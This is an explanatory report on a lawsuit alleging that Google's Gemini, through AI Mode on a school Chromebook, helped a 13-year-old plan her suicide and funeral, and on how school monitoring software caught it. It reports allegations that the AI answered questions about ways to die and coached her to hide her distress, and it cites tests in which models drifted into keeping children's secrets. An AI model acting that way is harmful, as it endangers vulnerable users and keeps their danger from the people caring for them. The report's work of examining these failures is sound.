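# School monitoring software and the discovery of a 13-year-old's suicide plan in the lawsuit over Google's Gemini

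## The lawsuit and how the plan was discovered

*Emma v. Google* is a lawsuit that a North Carolina couple brought against Google in November 2026 over what happened to their 13-year-old daughter. By the family's account, the girl spent months talking with Google's artificial intelligence on a laptop from her school, and with its help she planned her suicide and her funeral. On March 17, 2026, a program that her school used to scan students' writing flagged one of her documents. A warning reached her parents, who stopped her. She survived. The court papers call her Emma and her parents John and Jane Doe. (Anyone in the United States who is in crisis, or who knows someone who is, can call or text 988.)

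The parents are suing over Google's Gemini, which they allege never warned anyone. The warning came from separate software that the school used to monitor for signs of danger. Whether a school could count on the same result for another student depends on how such software works and who receives its alerts.

Nearly all public information about the events comes from the family's complaint, a press release from their lawyers, and news articles that draw on both. Google has replied only in general terms, and no court has tested the family's account.

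### The laptop, the account and the software

A Chromebook is a low-cost laptop that runs Google's Chrome operating system. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes it as the dominant student device in the United States and cites a market researcher's estimate that Chrome ran on 58% of the tablets shipped to schools in 2025, against 22% for Microsoft's system. Students sign in with a school account, which is a Google account that the school provides and administers, and the school decides which Google services they can open with it. Whatever a student writes in Google Docs, the company's online word processor, is stored in the account and not on the laptop, so a parent who has the password can open a document from somewhere else and watch the child type, as Emma's mother did.

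Gemini is the name of both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot app. Education Week (2026) describes AI Mode, which runs on those models, as "a chatbot-like tool built into Google search". A student can type a question there and continue the conversation, much as in the app.

Emma reached Gemini through AI Mode in Google Search. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. But it had left Search open, and AI Mode gave students much the same chatbot as the app. The school may not have had much choice. School administrators have complained that Google gave them no way to switch AI Mode off, according to a New York Times article that the San Francisco Examiner also carried and that Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks*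 (2026) excerpts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, similarly told PBS News that Google's AI search features had gone out to everybody by default.

Monitoring software, usually from an outside company, scans what students write and view on school devices or accounts for signs of danger. Jeff Patterson, the chief executive of Gaggle, which sells such software, said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the purpose is to find early warning signs and step in before a problem becomes a police matter. Nothing public connects Gaggle to Emma's school. A flag is the mark the software puts on text it identifies as possibly dangerous, and an alert is the message then sent to a person. The distinction matters because the accounts of Emma's case agree about the flag but conflict on what happened to the alert.

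### From the first chats to March 17

The family says that before December 2025, Emma was a straight-A seventh grader with no history of mental illness who played music, raced competitively and belonged to the Girl Scouts. She first encountered Google's AI when it answered an ordinary search, rather than by seeking out a chatbot, according to the press release on the lawyers' case page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Her heavy use of AI Mode began that December, the same month Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash.

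Emma's chats became more frequent through January and February. The lawyers write that over those weeks she became convinced that she had several major psychological disorders and that suicide was her only way out. They allege that Gemini answered her questions about ways to end her life and advised her on hiding her distress and self-harm from her parents, siblings and friends. In one message they quote, Emma wrote that she had felt happy three months earlier, that she was now probably severely depressed, and that no one knew.

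On February 13, 2026, she began a Google document titled "Funeral", according to *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), which the AI news site Bot Mutiny based on the complaint. The article adds that, by the family's account, she returned to the document over the next month with Gemini's help. She also told the AI outright that she was planning her own funeral, according to the New York Times excerpts. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini, late into the night and again as soon as she woke up. At one point she asked it how to stop what she called her addiction to asking it questions.

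The monitoring software flagged the "Funeral" document on Tuesday, March 17, 32 days after Emma started it. Her mother was away from home that evening. After the warning reached her, she logged into Emma's school account and watched her daughter type a suicide note in real time. Emma's father then stepped in. The published accounts don't describe how, but he was presumably at home or close enough to get there. The parents took Emma straight to an emergency psychiatric evaluation. She now goes to therapy every week.

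It is unclear whether the note was part of the "Funeral" document or a separate file. If they were the same file, the software may have detected the note itself within hours or minutes of its being written. If they were separate, the software had detected a month-old plan, and the mother discovered that the danger was immediate when she logged in.

Her parents had not known until that week that she had access to Gemini, because she could only use it on the Chromebook she had to use for school. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind."

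### Who received the alert

The published accounts give different versions of how the warning got from the software to the parents.

| Account | How the warning reached the parents |
|---|---|
| EdTech Law Center, the family's lawyers | A former counselor, who had left the school nine months before but still received alerts because the software was misconfigured, alerted the parents |
| Bot Mutiny, summarizing the complaint | The software flagged the document and sent a crisis alert, which let school staff intervene |
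| The New York Times, in Slashdot's excerpts | The school sent the parents a message that Emma was in "imminent danger" of self-harm |
| AFP, in The New Indian Express | The software flagged the document and the school notified the parents |
| Love | The school notified the parents |

Counting how many accounts support each version does not help much, because all five go back to the same complaint and the same lawyers. Some are copies; BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), for instance, is the AFP text. The wording in AFP and in Love could also be shorthand. A reporter with only a few hundred words might well write that the school notified the parents when the warning had started with the school's software, whoever passed it on.

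The New York Times account is harder to discount because it reports that the school sent a message and quotes two words of the warning, "imminent danger". But the lawyers use the same words for what the former counselor told the parents. Quite possibly both accounts describe a single message, and the journalists mistook a person with a school connection for the school.

The former counselor probably did receive the alert, as the lawyers say. Their version is the most specific of the five, and they represent the parents, who know who contacted them. It also doesn't obviously help their case, because a misconfigured program would be the fault of the school or the software company, neither of which the family is suing, and Google could cite it to argue that others share the blame. However, press releases are written to be striking, and a rescue by luck is more striking than a rescue by a system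 that worked as intended. It is much less certain whether the counselor called the parents directly or told former colleagues, who then wrote to them. Bot Mutiny's summary says that school staff intervened, which suggests it was the colleagues. The lawyers' version also doesn't rule out that the software sent the same alert to someone who still worked at the school.

If a current employee got the alert and called the parents, the system worked as intended. If the alert went only to someone who had left the school, the software correctly identified the danger to Emma but sent the warning to the wrong person, and her parents heard in time because that former employee acted on it. On the lawyers' version, the address had been wrong since about June 2025, nine months before March 2026 and before Emma first opened AI Mode, and nobody at the school had noticed. This case is therefore poor evidence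 that schools' alert routing works.

### What the family claims, and what a complaint proves

The defendants are Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc. Two small firms represent the family: the EdTech Law Center of Austin, Texas, which sues education technology companies, and Qureshi Law, a Los Angeles trial firm. AFP says this is the first known lawsuit to accuse Google of negligence for building AI into Chromebooks.

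Bot Mutiny lists eight causes of action, the legal grounds on which the family is suing Google. Two are for strict liability, one for a defective design and one for a failure to warn. Under strict liability, the family must show that the product was defective or lacked a necessary warning, and that this caused the harm, but not that Google was careless. Three more, for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, and general negligence, do require showing carelessness. The remaining three are fraudulent concealment (hiding an important fact that one had a duty to disclose), negligent infliction of emotional distress, and a violation of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026.

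The family alleges that Google wanted to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and co-founder Sergey Brin ordered Gemini built into the company's products. It also alleges that Google released Gemini 3 Flash months ahead of schedule although its leaders knew the model was dangerous. The family's lawyers rely on tests by KORA, an independent research group, as evidence of that danger. They also allege that Google gives ordinary account holders full transcripts of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts, so that neither schools nor parents can see what a child has been discussing. This last allegation is probably central to the concealment claim. It would also help explain why Emma's plan was discovered through a document rather than through the thousands of messages.

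A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, setting out what the plaintiffs believe happened and why the law entitles them to a remedy. Their lawyers must have some basis for the allegations, but nobody has yet questioned a witness, and the defendant has not yet submitted its own evidence. Google may well begin by asking a judge to dismiss the case. The judge would then assume that the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the judge rules for the family, the suit can go forward, but the family will not yet have proved anything about what Gemini did.

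Some of the allegations should be fairly easy to check, such as the thousands of messages in the chat records, the date on the "Funeral" document and the time of the flag. It will be much harder to show that the chats caused the crisis. The family's public evidence is mostly about timing: Emma had been well, and the heavy use and the crisis both began in December. That would fit a chatbot that led a healthy girl to believe she was ill, but it would also fit a girl who was becoming ill for some other reason and turned to the chatbot because of it. In the second case, the charge against Gemini would be that it made things worse and kept them hidden, which is a serious but different claim. The full chats might help to distinguish the two explanations, since they would show whether the disorders first came up in Emma's messages or Gemini's. Emma may also be able to testify, unlike 16-year-old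 Adam Raine, whose parents have brought a wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

The lawsuit could easily end without establishing who received the alert, because the family's case against Google depends on what Google's products did and failed to do. A jury might hear about the former counselor only briefly, or at length if Google argues that the school should have caught the problem sooner.

### Dates, replies and what is not public

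The suit was almost certainly filed on Monday, November 2, 2026, and announced on November 4, though the sources disagree on the filing date. AFP and the New York Times both report that it was filed that Monday, and Bot Mutiny gives the same date along with a state case number, 26CV507724. The lawyers' case page gives the filing date as November 4, and in their press release of that day the lawyers announce that they filed "today" in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California.

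The case also seems to have moved from state to federal court on November 4. The legal news service Law360 reported in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that it "was removed to California federal court Wednesday", and the Wednesday of that week was November 4. Only a defendant can remove a case, commonly on the ground that the two sides come from different states, so Google made the move. The file name of the lawyers' own copy of the complaint supports the date. It includes November 4 and the docket number 1-1, which is usually assigned to a state complaint when a defendant attaches it to a notice of removal. The change of court does not indicate which side is right. The family can ask a federal judge to send the case back, and if it stays, the federal court will still apply state law to claims like these. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of November 6, no court had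 ruled on any of the allegations.

Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP, "We are reviewing the claims in the lawsuit and we take this very seriously." The company also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Emma had been able to keep going back "over and over and over again", and that whatever safeguards Google had put in place were obviously insufficient. In these reports, Google neither disputes nor concedes any particular event in the family's timeline, though a concession would be unlikely in the first week of a lawsuit.

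A second lawsuit is easy to confuse with this one. On December 1, 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and are not seeking money, according to the Associated Press report *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (News 12 Westchester, 2026). They argue that Google essentially forces students to use its chatbot at school and that this harms their education, according to *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (Mion, 2026). A ruling in that case could change what students find on their Chromebooks, but it would not establish what happened to Emma.

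Many details of what happened on March 17 are not public. Neither the lawyers' press release nor the news reports name the monitoring software or the company behind it, or explain what the misconfiguration was. The text of the alert has not been released, apart perhaps from the words "imminent danger". The reports do not give the time of the flag, so we don't know how long the warning took to reach Emma's parents. They also do not say whether anyone at the software company looked at the document before the alert went out, or whether the software had flagged anything of Emma's before. It might have, since a document called "Funeral" had been in her account for more than a month, and an earlier alert could have gone to the same former counselor or to nobody. The family's lawyers have quoted a handful of Emma's thousands of messages, and the full chats are not public.

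Some of this may come out in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over documents to the other. But the logs that would settle the question of the alert probably belong to the school and the software company. Neither is a party to the case, so one side or the other would have to subpoena the logs.

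## What Google's safeguards did and allegedly failed to do

A school can block an AI product, and the company behind it can limit what a minor's account can open. It can also train the model to decline dangerous requests and to urge a student in crisis to talk to someone. The company can show her a crisis line and warn a person outside the chat. Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, but the family alleges that nothing Google built led Emma to anyone who could help.

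### Blocking the chatbot but not Search

Google gives schools a switch for the Gemini app in the admin console, the website where a school manages its Google accounts. Emma's school had blocked the app, but AI Mode had no switch of its own.

*Feature Request*, a school administrator's post on a Google forum, described the same problem. Google's support staff confirmed that the school could not restrict AI Mode. The administrator had blocked the Gemini app, but users could still reach "the same chatbots" through a button on every search page. Someone replied that AI Mode was a consumer feature, outside the settings for school accounts. The only workaround offered was to block certain web addresses on the network or in the browser, which might also disrupt ordinary searches.

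A school could also turn off Search altogether, along with Google's voice assistant, and Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains how. But according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety assessment of the AI features in Search, students on a Chromebook can still open Google's search page in the browser unless the school blocks google.com.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaint claims that Google built in AI Mode so that nobody could turn it off. For most schools this is effectively true, because no setting gave students Search without the AI. Google could reply that the school was free to block google.com entirely, but few schools that run on Google laptops can do without it. A Google spokesperson made a similar point about families when Common Sense Media published its assessment in July 2026, telling Axios that parents can turn off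 Search entirely (*Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026). That would not have helped Emma's parents, because the school ran her account and they did not know she had access to Gemini.

That month, four months after Emma's crisis, eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) noted that schools and families still had no dedicated control for turning off the generated answers while keeping ordinary results.

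When the school blocked the Gemini app, it also blocked the version that Google had adapted for students. According to Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*, users under 18 get stricter content filters in that app, an introduction to how AI works, and an automatic check of the answer to their first factual question. Emma probably would not have been much safer there. Common Sense Media rated the school app "High Risk" in January 2026, partly because of unsafe behavior in conversations about mental health, according to the nonprofit's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. It later gave the AI features in Search its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk".

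### Limits by age

Google treats every student in a primary or secondary school as a minor unless the school marks the student as an adult. Google's help page about accounts for these students, as of March 2026, lists what changes for minors in Search. SafeSearch, a filter aimed mostly at explicit material, is on by default. Students can't open Search Labs, where Google offers experimental features. In some countries they can see AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear above search results. The page has nothing about AI Mode.

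An administrator could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from this. The forum post treats AI Mode as a Labs feature, and if it had been one, the age limit should have kept students out. But AI Mode had probably already become a regular part of Search, since Google's help page for it directs people to Labs only for "first access to new and experimental features in AI Mode".

A student's age seems to have made little difference once she was in AI Mode. Common Sense Media found a single Search experience for everyone under 18, with a few additions such as media literacy lessons and more frequent reminders that AI makes mistakes. Its testers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old and saw no meaningful difference in how the product behaved. When they raised drug and alcohol use, no answer showed any sign that the AI had recognized the user as a minor, and only 2 of 60 suggested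 talking to a trusted adult.

The family alleges that Google put Gemini into its school products without properly warning schools and parents, which let minors use it unsupervised for long stretches, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting. The article adds that Emma first used AI Mode in the fall of 2025, mostly for schoolwork, and only later began writing about her family, stress and self-harm.

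### What KORA tested

Google also trains its models to refuse some requests and to steer people toward help. The family alleges that Gemini instead answered Emma's questions about ways to end her life and coached her on hiding her distress. To show that the model was defective and that this was not an isolated conversation, the complaint relies on KORA, the independent group whose child safety tests were discussed earlier.

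KORA tests models with simulated children. In its published standard procedure, one AI model writes 6,000 short outlines of situations, eight for each combination of 25 risks, three age groups and ten motives a child might have. A second model expands each outline into a detailed scenario. A third then plays the child and exchanges three messages with the model under test, and a fourth grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. By default, the tested model gets no information about the user's age, but KORA can also run the same scenario with the child's age range included in the model's instructions.

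*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, a post by Herlin, reports results for 32 models from nine companies. On average, the models failed nearly half of the scenarios. Mental health was among the weakest areas, with an average score of 28%. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's had 55%, and Google's scored lower. The Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

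This supports the direction of the complaint's claim, but not its exact numbers. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA as finding that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health issues appropriately 7% of the time. Herlin gives neither figure. "33% lower" is also ambiguous. If the older model had scored 60%, a drop of a third would put the newer one at 40%, while a drop of 33 percentage points would put it at 27%.

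The 7% figure is plausible, since the field averages 28% and Google is near the bottom. But it probably does not mean that Gemini mishandled 93% of conversations about suicide, because KORA lists self-harm and eating disorders as a separate risk. The lawyers' press release is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. EdTech Law Center writes that the model failed "dozens of metrics" for youth mental health and passed only three. KORA has only 25 or 26 risks, most of them about other things, so the lawyers must be counting smaller categories, perhaps each risk at each age. KORA publishes its scores, so Google's experts should be able to check these claims quickly.

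KORA's results are less relevant to another of the family's allegations, that Google's leaders knew the model was dangerous and released it anyway. Google released Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*, and an outside group normally couldn't have tested it before then. Evidence of what Google's leaders knew would have to come from the company's own tests and emails.

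The release date also raises a smaller problem, because Emma's heavy use began sometime that December. If it began in the first half of the month, it began with an older model, quite possibly the one the lawyers describe as safer. The chat records should show which model answered her and when.

### From a model to AI Mode in a school account

KORA's benchmark sends its messages directly to the model. A student using AI Mode gets the model plus whatever Google has built around it, including web searches, hidden instructions, filters, and a fallback that shows ordinary links when the system has low confidence in an answer. Any of these could make AI Mode safer than the model alone, and some could make it less safe.

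KORA separately tests finished apps through the same screens a child would see, with the company's filters on. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47% of 1,144 conversations across 11 apps got a failing grade, about the same rate as for bare models. The two tests cover different systems, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to assume that a company's added safeguards make up for a weak model. Apps built for school did better than the others, but AI Mode in a school account is a general search feature, not an app built for school.

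It matters a lot whether AI Mode informed the model that the user was a child. All 32 models improved when KORA gave them the child's age, by 26 points on average and by 14 in psychological and emotional safety, so they could do better than they did by default. Common Sense Media found that AI Mode mostly answered minors as if they were adults, which suggests that KORA's default results are more relevant to Emma's case.

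Even so, the benchmark is only indirect evidence about Emma's chats. A model that scores badly with simulated teenagers is more likely to have failed a real one, which makes the family's account more believable, but the benchmark can't show what Gemini told her.

By contrast, Koetsier's *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* reports that Gemini 3 was the first model to get a perfect score on CARE, a test of how AI responds to signs of self-harm. CARE's creator had previously tested 22 major models, and all had failed key safeguards. Koetsier writes only "Gemini 3", which could be a different model from Gemini 3 Flash. The test's makers want to extend it to real multi-turn conversations, where they think much work remains. A model could well recognize a single alarming message every time and still respond badly to a troubled teenager over an evening of conversation.

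There is little evidence about newer models. Google reports in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* that the next Flash model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety and that its safety performance was similar to or better than Gemini 3 Flash's. Similar performance is not very reassuring if the family is right about Gemini 3 Flash. An independent researcher tested eight models in fourteen short scenarios and posted *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation* on a Google forum. Seven of the eight accepted the role of a person's sole support in a crisis, including at least one of the two Gemini models tested, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview. This is one person's small study, but it concerns the kind of dependence that the family describes.

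### Why long conversations are harder

A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a girl has written for an hour as though her illness were certain and secrecy were necessary, those assumptions are part of the text the model works from. If it has already agreed with her five times, it is more likely to agree a sixth time, and each step can look small.

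Tests from the past two years fit this explanation. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. In short exchanges, the chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted-sounding answers to clear mental health prompts. In longer conversations, their performance "degraded dramatically", and they missed hints the user had given during the conversation.

The safety-testing group apgard saw the same pattern in 2026, when it used KORA's tools to run 1,380 scenarios on 18 models. The worst failures usually began with empathetic, cautious replies. The model then gradually adopted the child's view of the problem and ended up giving advice or helping to keep a secret. Requests to conceal self-harm were among the hardest cases, and scores there stayed low even when the model had information indicating that the user was a child. The family alleges something similar about Gemini's advice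 on hiding her distress.

More context can also help. Common Sense Media found AI Mode better than AI Overviews at connecting a worrying symptom with the user's earlier searches. In one test, AI Mode urged emergency care, while AI Overviews treated the problem as a skin complaint. But when someone opens a new chat, the warning signs from the old one may be gone. Axios reports that testers who had shared signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with another company's product, Anthropic's Claude, could still get information about harmful substances in a new chat.

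None of these tests involved nearly as much use as Emma's, which had reached thousands of messages a month by March. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations don't capture the effects of weeks of use. The research gives good reason to think that safeguards weaken over a long chat, but any estimate of how much they weaken over three months is mostly a guess.

### Crisis lines and the April 2026 update

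Google says it shows crisis hotlines when they are relevant. According to 凤凰网, the complaint alleges that Gemini failed to direct Emma to real-world help in time. The best outside check of AI Mode on this point is Common Sense Media's assessment, for which testers used minors' accounts between May 19 and July 1, 2026. They identified 214 prompts for each feature that clearly called for a hotline or medical referral, and counted how often one appeared.

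| Subject of the prompt | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for a referral | 77% | 58% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 96% | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect |
| Psychosis | 89% | 47% |
| Substance use | 77% | 63% |
| Eating disorders | 65% | 38% |

The 96% is the best evidence in Google's favor, since Common Sense Media's passing mark is 95%. AI Overviews, not AI Mode, drove the failing result on suicide. Google rejected the whole assessment. Its spokesperson told Axios that the test used "ambiguous and contrived queries" and that the company could not reproduce the findings. Common Sense Media replied that the inconsistency was the problem, since the same words might get a hotline one day and a list of links the next. Its institute takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, both tied to competitors of Google, though it says funders have no part in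 its testing.

A safeguard that catches most suicidal messages can still miss some when a person sends many. If AI Mode caught 96% of them, and each result was independent of the others, a student who sent 50 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer without a referral. She would also see about 48 referrals. If AI Mode worked as well in the winter as in the summer tests, Emma probably saw crisis messages many times.

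On April 7, 2026, three weeks after Emma's parents learned of her plan, the public broadcaster KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* that Google had changed Gemini's safeguards. Google had worked with clinical experts to redesign a panel headed "Help is available". Once a conversation triggers the panel, the option to contact a professional stays visible until the conversation ends. Google also wrote that it had trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. That training would be directly relevant to Emma, who had become convinced that she had several major disorders.

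The update came too late for Emma, and it may not have reached AI Mode, the product she used. KQED describes it as a change to the Gemini chatbot and does not mention AI Mode. When Common Sense Media began testing in May, some disclosures in AI Mode still produced only a list of links, including forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. Either AI Mode did not have the new panel or the panel often failed to appear. Google told the nonprofit that it had since fixed the responses to some of the prompts in the assessment.

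In the AFP story that BNN Bloomberg carried, Google pointed to AI Mode's safeguards, and Andrew Liddell, a lawyer for the family, answered that Emma could keep going back. Both statements can be true, because a crisis message does not end a conversation. In March 2026, the family of a Florida man who had died sued Google over his chats with Gemini, and the company replied that the chatbot had repeatedly referred him to a hotline.

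The apgard researchers warn that mentioning a support line does not make a reply safe if the reply also helps with the harmful plan. Emma's full chats would show how often Gemini offered her help and what it wrote next when she ignored the offer.

### A warning to someone outside the chat

The family alleges that Google's products never alerted anyone, and Google has not publicly disputed this. The protections Google describes in its replies to the lawsuit and to Common Sense Media, such as hotlines, urgent support and trusted resources, all appear on the user's own screen. Google does not claim that it had a way to alert a parent or school that a student was in danger. AI Mode therefore most likely had no such alert in March 2026, rather than one that failed.

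Without it, Emma's safety depended more on the other safeguards. A hotline helps only if the person in crisis decides to use it, and Emma, who was 13, was trying hard to keep anyone from finding out, according to her family. Herlin found that the models that most often pointed children to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult also tended to be the safest overall, but the child still has to decide whether to talk to that adult. If the family is right that Google withholds the transcripts of student chats, an adult who had grown suspicious could not have read the full conversations either.

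## What school monitoring software can read

If Google's products sent no alert, as the family alleges, any automatic warning about Emma had to come from the school's monitoring software, which could only flag text that reached it. These programs mostly collect students' text from the school's cloud accounts or from the browser, and many schools also run a filter on their network. A program that scans all of a student's documents may still have no access to her AI chats.

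### Accounts, browsers and networks

A school connects monitoring software to its cloud accounts by giving the software company standing permission to read the files or email of every student in a chosen group. GoGuardian's *Enable Google Docs Coverage* describes the procedure for Beacon, the monitoring company's product for detecting signs of self-harm and violence. An administrator copies a few codes into Google's admin console, and within about a day Beacon can review whatever students write or edit in Google Docs. This includes what a student types on her own phone at night as well as on a Chromebook in class, because the text is saved to the same account.

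But the connection only covers what is stored in the account, and neither a Google search nor a chat in AI Mode creates a document. Beacon's alerts about documents also come without screenshots or browsing history, so they don't show what the student was doing in other tabs.

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside Chrome and can read the pages a student opens. The school installs it through the student's account, and GoGuardian says its extensions work whenever the student is signed in to that account in the browser. They can pick up searches, websites and some AI chats. For use at home, the school can switch off GoGuardian's review of student activity outside school hours or limit it to Chromebooks. An extension in Chrome can't read what a student types into an app on her phone.

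A network filter can read much less. GoGuardian sells one that covers every device on a school's network without needing software on each device. It uses DNS, the internet's address directory. Before a laptop can open google.com, it has to look up the site's address, and the filter can block that lookup. The filter can therefore detect which site a student tried to open, but not what she typed there or whether she used AI Mode or an ordinary search on that site. Some other network filters decrypt the traffic and can read more. At a student's home, the laptop uses the family's internet connection, which the school's network filter normally doesn't cover.

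| Route | Document being written | Search | Both sides of an AI chat | At home and at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud connection | Yes, on any device | No | Only if the account stores the chat and the software can read it | Yes |
| Browser extension | Yes, if the product can read documents on the page | Yes | On supported chat sites | If the school leaves it on |
| DNS filter | No | No, only the site's name | No | Normally no |

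### The main products and their reach

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) recorded what 14 monitoring companies wrote on their websites between February and June 2024. The table uses its findings for six well-known products and adds newer details from GoGuardian's documentation.

| Product | How it gets students' words |
|---|---|
| Gaggle | School accounts |
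| GoGuardian Beacon | Browser extension or app on the device; school accounts for Gmail, Outlook and, since June 2026, Google Docs |
| Securly Aware | School accounts; public social media posts |
| Lightspeed Alert | Software on school devices; direct connections to online services |
| Bark | Browser extension; school accounts |
| ManagedMethods | School accounts, including direct connections |

The list is probably incomplete. O'Daffer and colleagues also recorded Gaggle and Securly as monitoring web browsers. A connection to school accounts wouldn't normally allow this, so both companies likely had another way to monitor browsers that their websites didn't make clear. All six companies advertised round-the-clock monitoring, but a school can buy that feature and not use it. A school may also have bought a cheaper version with fewer features. GoGuardian, for example, offers its direct connections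 to Gmail, Outlook and Google Docs only with the more complete Beacon licenses.

These companies monitor a majority of American K-12 students, according to the best current estimate, which comes from Bloomberg and is cited in Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*. Public schools alone have roughly 50 million students, so a majority means at least 25 million. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that no up-to-date public data exist, though they cite a 2022 report in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools used such software. These figures don't show how many students have their AI chats scanned, and that number is probably much smaller.

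Coverage can differ even within one school. A district in Lawrence, Kansas, paid more than $162,000 for Gaggle and then exempted its student journalists after they objected on free speech grounds, according to Mollenkamp (2025), in *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?*

### What federal law requires

Lightspeed Systems' *10 Things Parents Need to Know About Student Safety Monitoring* says the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires schools with federal funding to monitor online activity on school devices. O'Daffer and colleagues describe CIPA as a law about web filtering, which blocks content, and distinguish that from monitoring.

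The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that get discounted internet access through the federal E-Rate program to block obscene and certain other harmful images. Their safety policies must also include "monitoring the online activities of minors", but the act states that it does not require schools to track the internet use of any identifiable person. A school can probably satisfy the monitoring rule by having a teacher walk around the computer lab and look at screens.

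CIPA therefore doesn't require a school to buy software that looks for signs of suicide, to read documents and AI chats, or to monitor anything at night. It also sets no standard for how well such software must work. FERPA, the main student privacy law, lets schools share identifiable student information with contractors that do work for them. Two schools could both comply with federal law even if one might have been able to read Emma's chats and the other read nothing she wrote.

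### The market for scanning AI chats

Scanning students' AI chats became a selling point in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reports that several vendors sent educators grim warnings before the school year. One wrote that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly". According to Gizmodo, Julie O'Brien of GoGuardian told Bloomberg that AI chats came up in nearly every meeting with customers. These companies profit from fear about students' AI use, but the danger may still be real.

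Lightspeed gave Bloomberg a breakdown of the problematic conversations it had found. Character.ai, where users chat with invented characters, accounted for 45.9%, ChatGPT for 37%, and all other services for 17.2%. These shares also depend on which chatbots students use and which ones Lightspeed can read, so they don't establish that Character.ai is the most dangerous. A product that can't read AI Mode, for example, will report no problematic conversations there even if students are having them.

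GoGuardian advertised that Beacon could find subtle signs of self-harm in chats on platforms "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, and Talkie-AI". Its June 2026 overview of Beacon lists only "popular AI chat sites", so a school could not tell whether that included AI Mode.

In July 2026, about four months after Emma's crisis, GoGuardian began testing a feature that saves both the student's messages and the AI's replies. GoGuardian's *Review AI Activity with Prompt Visibility* dates the trial to July 9 to 24 and describes full conversations as new to GoGuardian Admin, the company's filtering product. On July 15, GoGuardian (2026) still listed the feature as upcoming for Beacon, the company's safety product.

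By November, according to GoGuardian, the feature supported ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AI Mode, Google Search, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini Notebook. Character.ai was not on the list. The feature captures only text in a browser, so it misses images, voice and separate apps. It labels most conversations as concerning, appropriate or in need of context, but it doesn't label Google searches or AI Overviews. GoGuardian describes it as a tool for reporting and investigation, which suggests that someone at the school has to look through the conversations.

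GoGuardian can capture AI Mode chats only if the school has also changed a Chrome setting so that students can't share the contents of pages and files with AI Mode. A school that hasn't changed the setting could see AI Mode on the list of supported products and assume that its students' chats were being captured when they weren't.

### Why the document went unflagged for 32 days

Nobody has publicly explained why the software didn't flag "Funeral" until March 17, and every explanation here is unconfirmed.

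The simplest explanation for the delay is that the document didn't look dangerous at first. EdTech Law Center writes that Gemini gave Emma advice on composing a eulogy and suggested quotes and songs for the funeral. For weeks the document may have held little else, and a page of songs and quotations could pass for a school assignment. The software may have flagged it on the day she added something more explicit. In that case, the software could read the document all along, and the delay came from how it classified the text.

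The software may also not have been reading the document the whole time. The school could have connected its accounts late, or the product may have read documents only through the browser, as Beacon did until June 10, 2026, when GoGuardian's *Beacon adds Google Docs API integration* (2026) announced a direct connection. Because Emma was using a school Chromebook, software that read through the browser should still have seen the document, unless the school had turned off monitoring at home. In that case, it would have missed whatever she wrote there in the evenings. If the time of the flag shows that the software caught text Emma had just typed at home that evening, home monitoring was on.

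Another possibility is that the software flagged the document earlier and nobody responded. The lawyers say the former counselor acted on the March 17 alert. The counselor would probably have acted on an earlier one too, so any earlier alert more likely went to someone else or sat unread on the school's dashboard.

Google Docs keeps a history of changes to each document. Comparing Emma's with the software's logs should show which explanation is right.

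### Why no alert about the chats is reported

The most likely reason is that the software couldn't read AI Mode. A product connected only to the school's accounts would have had access to the "Funeral" document but not to the conversations that went into it. Even GoGuardian, which was already selling AI chat detection, didn't offer full transcripts until that summer.

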